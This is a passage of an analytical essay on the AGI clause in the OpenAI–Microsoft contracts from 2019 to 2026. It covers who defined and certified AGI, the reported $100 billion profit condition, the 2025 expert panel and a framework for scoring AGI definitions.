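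| Terms from | Threshold for AGI | Who decided | What the decider stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Control of the new system, free of Microsoft's licence |
| 2023 (reported) | As before, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI's board | The same, but only once OpenAI could pay those investors in full |
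| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declared AGI and an expert panel verified it | For OpenAI, an end to revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights; for the panel, unknown |
| April 2026 | None in the published terms | Nobody | Nothing |

### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

When OpenAI announced the partnership on 22 July 2019, it said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The 36-page contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract uses the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI with one change.

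The Charter refers to "highly autonomous systems" and the contract to "a highly autonomous system", so a collection of specialised programs could arguably satisfy the Charter but not the contract. Otherwise the contract is as vague as the Charter.

According to OpenAI's description, quoted by VentureBeat, its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and the AGI system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft would keep its rights to older models but have no rights to the most valuable one. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* explains that the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of the new capabilities.

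The nonprofit whose board would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI had a stake in the verdict. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above the cap to the nonprofit. Declaring AGI would also have left the nonprofit with a system it could withhold or license on new terms, but would have antagonised Microsoft, which supplied money and computing power.

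OpenAI could benefit from the clause without using it. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* points out that the board's power to declare AGI gave the company leverage in renegotiating the contract. In the renegotiation, Microsoft fought hard to keep its access to future technology, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get*.

### The reported $100 billion condition

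In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved under a 2023 agreement "only when" OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The figure came from the limits on investors' returns, not from any theory of intelligence. It protected Microsoft, because the board could not declare AGI and restrict the licence until OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay its early investors in full. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* also reports a source's claim that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that is right, an early declaration would have harmed Microsoft less than most accounts suggest.

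Later accounts changed the condition. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* says a model would count as AGI as soon as it generated $100 billion in profit, which makes profit a sufficient condition, whereas "only when" makes it a necessary one. The Decoder describes profit as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

The accounts also tend to drop the word "ability". An accountant can check profits a company has already made, but whether a system could make $100 billion depends on future prices, costs and competitors. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and to make no annual profit until 2029. A declaration was therefore many years away if the clause required actual profits, but OpenAI could have used a forecast to argue for one if the clause required only the ability to make them.

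### Why profit is a poor measure of competence

Profit already earned has some advantages as a threshold. Auditors can check it, the parties can fix the amount in advance, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. But profit also depends on things unrelated to a system's competence.

If a program that only chooses which advertisements to show people earned $10 billion a year, it would reach $100 billion in ten years without improving. Treating it as AGI would be a false acceptance, because it still couldn't do other tasks, such as writing a letter.

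A system that could do any office job as well as the median employee would never make a profit if it used $60 worth of computation to do an hour's work that employers can buy for $40. The test would therefore falsely reject it. A cheaper system might also fail if five companies sold equally good ones, because competition would push the price down towards the cost. General competence could then be widely available without any developer reaching the profit threshold.

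The errors the clause risked depend on how the parties combined its conditions. If profit alone was enough, both errors were possible. If the system also had to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, the advertising program would fail the test, and the profit condition could only add false rejections. False rejections would have benefited Microsoft, because its rights continued until OpenAI reached AGI.

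### The expert panel of October 2025

Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI on 11 September, and the definitive agreement followed on 28 October. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would verify the declaration. Microsoft also gained rights through 2032 to OpenAI's models and products, including models developed after AGI. The clause therefore no longer served its original purpose of denying Microsoft access to AGI.

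The verdict still affected Microsoft's rights and revenue. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, and its share of OpenAI's revenue until verification. Its exclusive rights would last "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", but the announcement doesn't specify whether that meant OpenAI's declaration or the panel's decision.

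*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%. Verification would have saved OpenAI $20 on every $100 of revenue. Microsoft would have lost that $20 but recovered about $5.40 through its 27% stake in OpenAI, leaving it about $14.60 worse off before tax. Fortune (2025) values the stake at around $135 billion.

Delay would also have been valuable to Microsoft. If OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion a year, Microsoft's share would be $6 billion, or about $16 million a day. A three-month trial of the system in real jobs would add about $1.5 billion to what OpenAI owed. The companies would have had reason to argue over the test's length as well as its contents.

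OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also stood to gain from a verdict that AGI had been reached. OpenAI says the Foundation owns shares in the company and will receive significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Ending the payments to Microsoft would have made those shares more valuable.

### What the panel would have needed

A panel can be a better judge than OpenAI's board if the panel's members gain nothing from either verdict. Whether they would have gained depends on who chose and paid them, which the companies didn't disclose in their announcements. The October announcement has only one sentence about the panel, as TechRadar notes, and includes no members' names, tests or pass mark.

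On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same", but they described neither. The panel might have applied the 2019 wording, the profit condition or something else. The profit condition no longer had an obvious basis, because OpenAI had replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, which left early investors with no maximum to reach.

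To apply the 2019 wording, the panel would have needed a list of occupations, a rule for weighting them, a specified group of workers to compare the system with, and a pass mark. It would also have needed access to the system, including any unreleased version, and the right to test it on new tasks rather than rely on OpenAI's results. The companies could have reduced conflicts of interest by each naming one member and letting those two choose a third, with fees that did not depend on the verdict. Outsiders could have checked the decision if the panel had published its reasons.

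Under the published process, the panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, but it had no announced power to act if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI under these terms, though a company might stay quiet to avoid regulation.

### Fixed terms in 2026

While the clause was still in force, Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called a contractual dispute "almost inevitable", given the opaque agreement and the sums at stake. The companies amended the contract instead. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to an undisclosed cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

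Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. He is probably right about the payments, and exclusivity has ended whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI. But the announcement doesn't mention the panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, which under the October terms could end early if the panel verified AGI. Part of the old trigger may still apply. The companies also gave no reason for the change, so it isn't evidence that they found AGI impossible to verify.

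Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, but by then the published payment terms no longer depended on whether he was right. Fixed dates determine who pays whom without requiring anyone to certify AGI. They do not limit the commercial use of a powerful system, so anyone who wants such a limit still needs some kind of threshold.

### Assessing a definition and its certifier

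In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones proposes a framework, DAF-AGI, for deciding whether a definition of AGI is fit to settle such disputes. It scores a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria and gives no total. The Charter's definition scores partial on all five:

| Criterion | What it asks | What the Charter leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Could competent judges agree on whether a system had passed? | Whether it is enough that a system could do the work, or employers must actually use it |
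| Generality | Does it fix a broad range of tasks in advance, or require success in unfamiliar conditions? | Which occupations count |
| Autonomy | Does it say whether the system must act on its own, in terms a judge can check? | How to check that a system is "highly autonomous" |
| Comparison | Does it state a precise standard? | Which workers, and at what cost and quality |
| Stability | Will the same rule mean the same thing over time? | How to update the list of occupations |

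Aguilera Briones does not score contractual thresholds. Under the framework's rules, though, a threshold of $100 billion in earned profit would score well on testability and comparison, since the amount is exact and the standard need not be human. It would score badly on generality and autonomy because it measures neither.

OpenAI plans to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but the target has no stable definition. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" at that point. A developer that waits until then to define its target can fit the definition to whatever it has built.

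DAF-AGI also includes an audit of who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies it, which outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can revise the rule. The audit does not score these facts or treat an interest as proof that a verdict is wrong. In the original contract, OpenAI supplied the definition, had an interest in the verdict and certified it. The 2025 version moved part of the certification outside the company. Both companies could renegotiate the terms, but a government that relied on the same definition would have had no say in them.

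The audit gives different results for other company thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, leaves the final decision to the company's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic's scaling policy also keeps certification inside the company, but it provides for risk reports and a public record of changes, and aims for independent outside review. The contract had one advantage over both policies. Microsoft would lose money if OpenAI declared AGI too early, so it had a strong incentive to scrutinise the claim.

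Aguilera Briones then applies several families of definitions to one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks:

| Family | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Success on tasks | Passes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
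| Capability levels | Depth and breadth of performance | Does not pass |
| Psychometric | A full profile of mental abilities | Does not pass |
| Skill acquisition | Efficient learning of new tasks | Does not pass |
| Deflationary | Nothing, as it rejects any single threshold | No verdict |

The phrase "well-educated adult" doesn't specify how a system must compare with that adult, which is part of the disagreement. A system can meet a performance definition by beating the adult on a selected set of tasks, but the psychometric definition requires it to match the adult in every domain, including long-term memory.

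These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and newer results could change some of them. The skill-acquisition verdict, for example, relies on a score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3. Even if the verdicts changed, someone would still have to choose which definition governs.

Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, sorted them into families, worded the claim and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that this doesn't validate the framework. The low scores for the performance family are especially weak evidence, because Aguilera Briones combined common formulations to create the definition scored there. Independent raters could test the framework by scoring the same five families on the same five criteria. Two raters choosing among the three levels at random would agree on about eight of the 25 scores, so useful agreement would have to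 be well above that.
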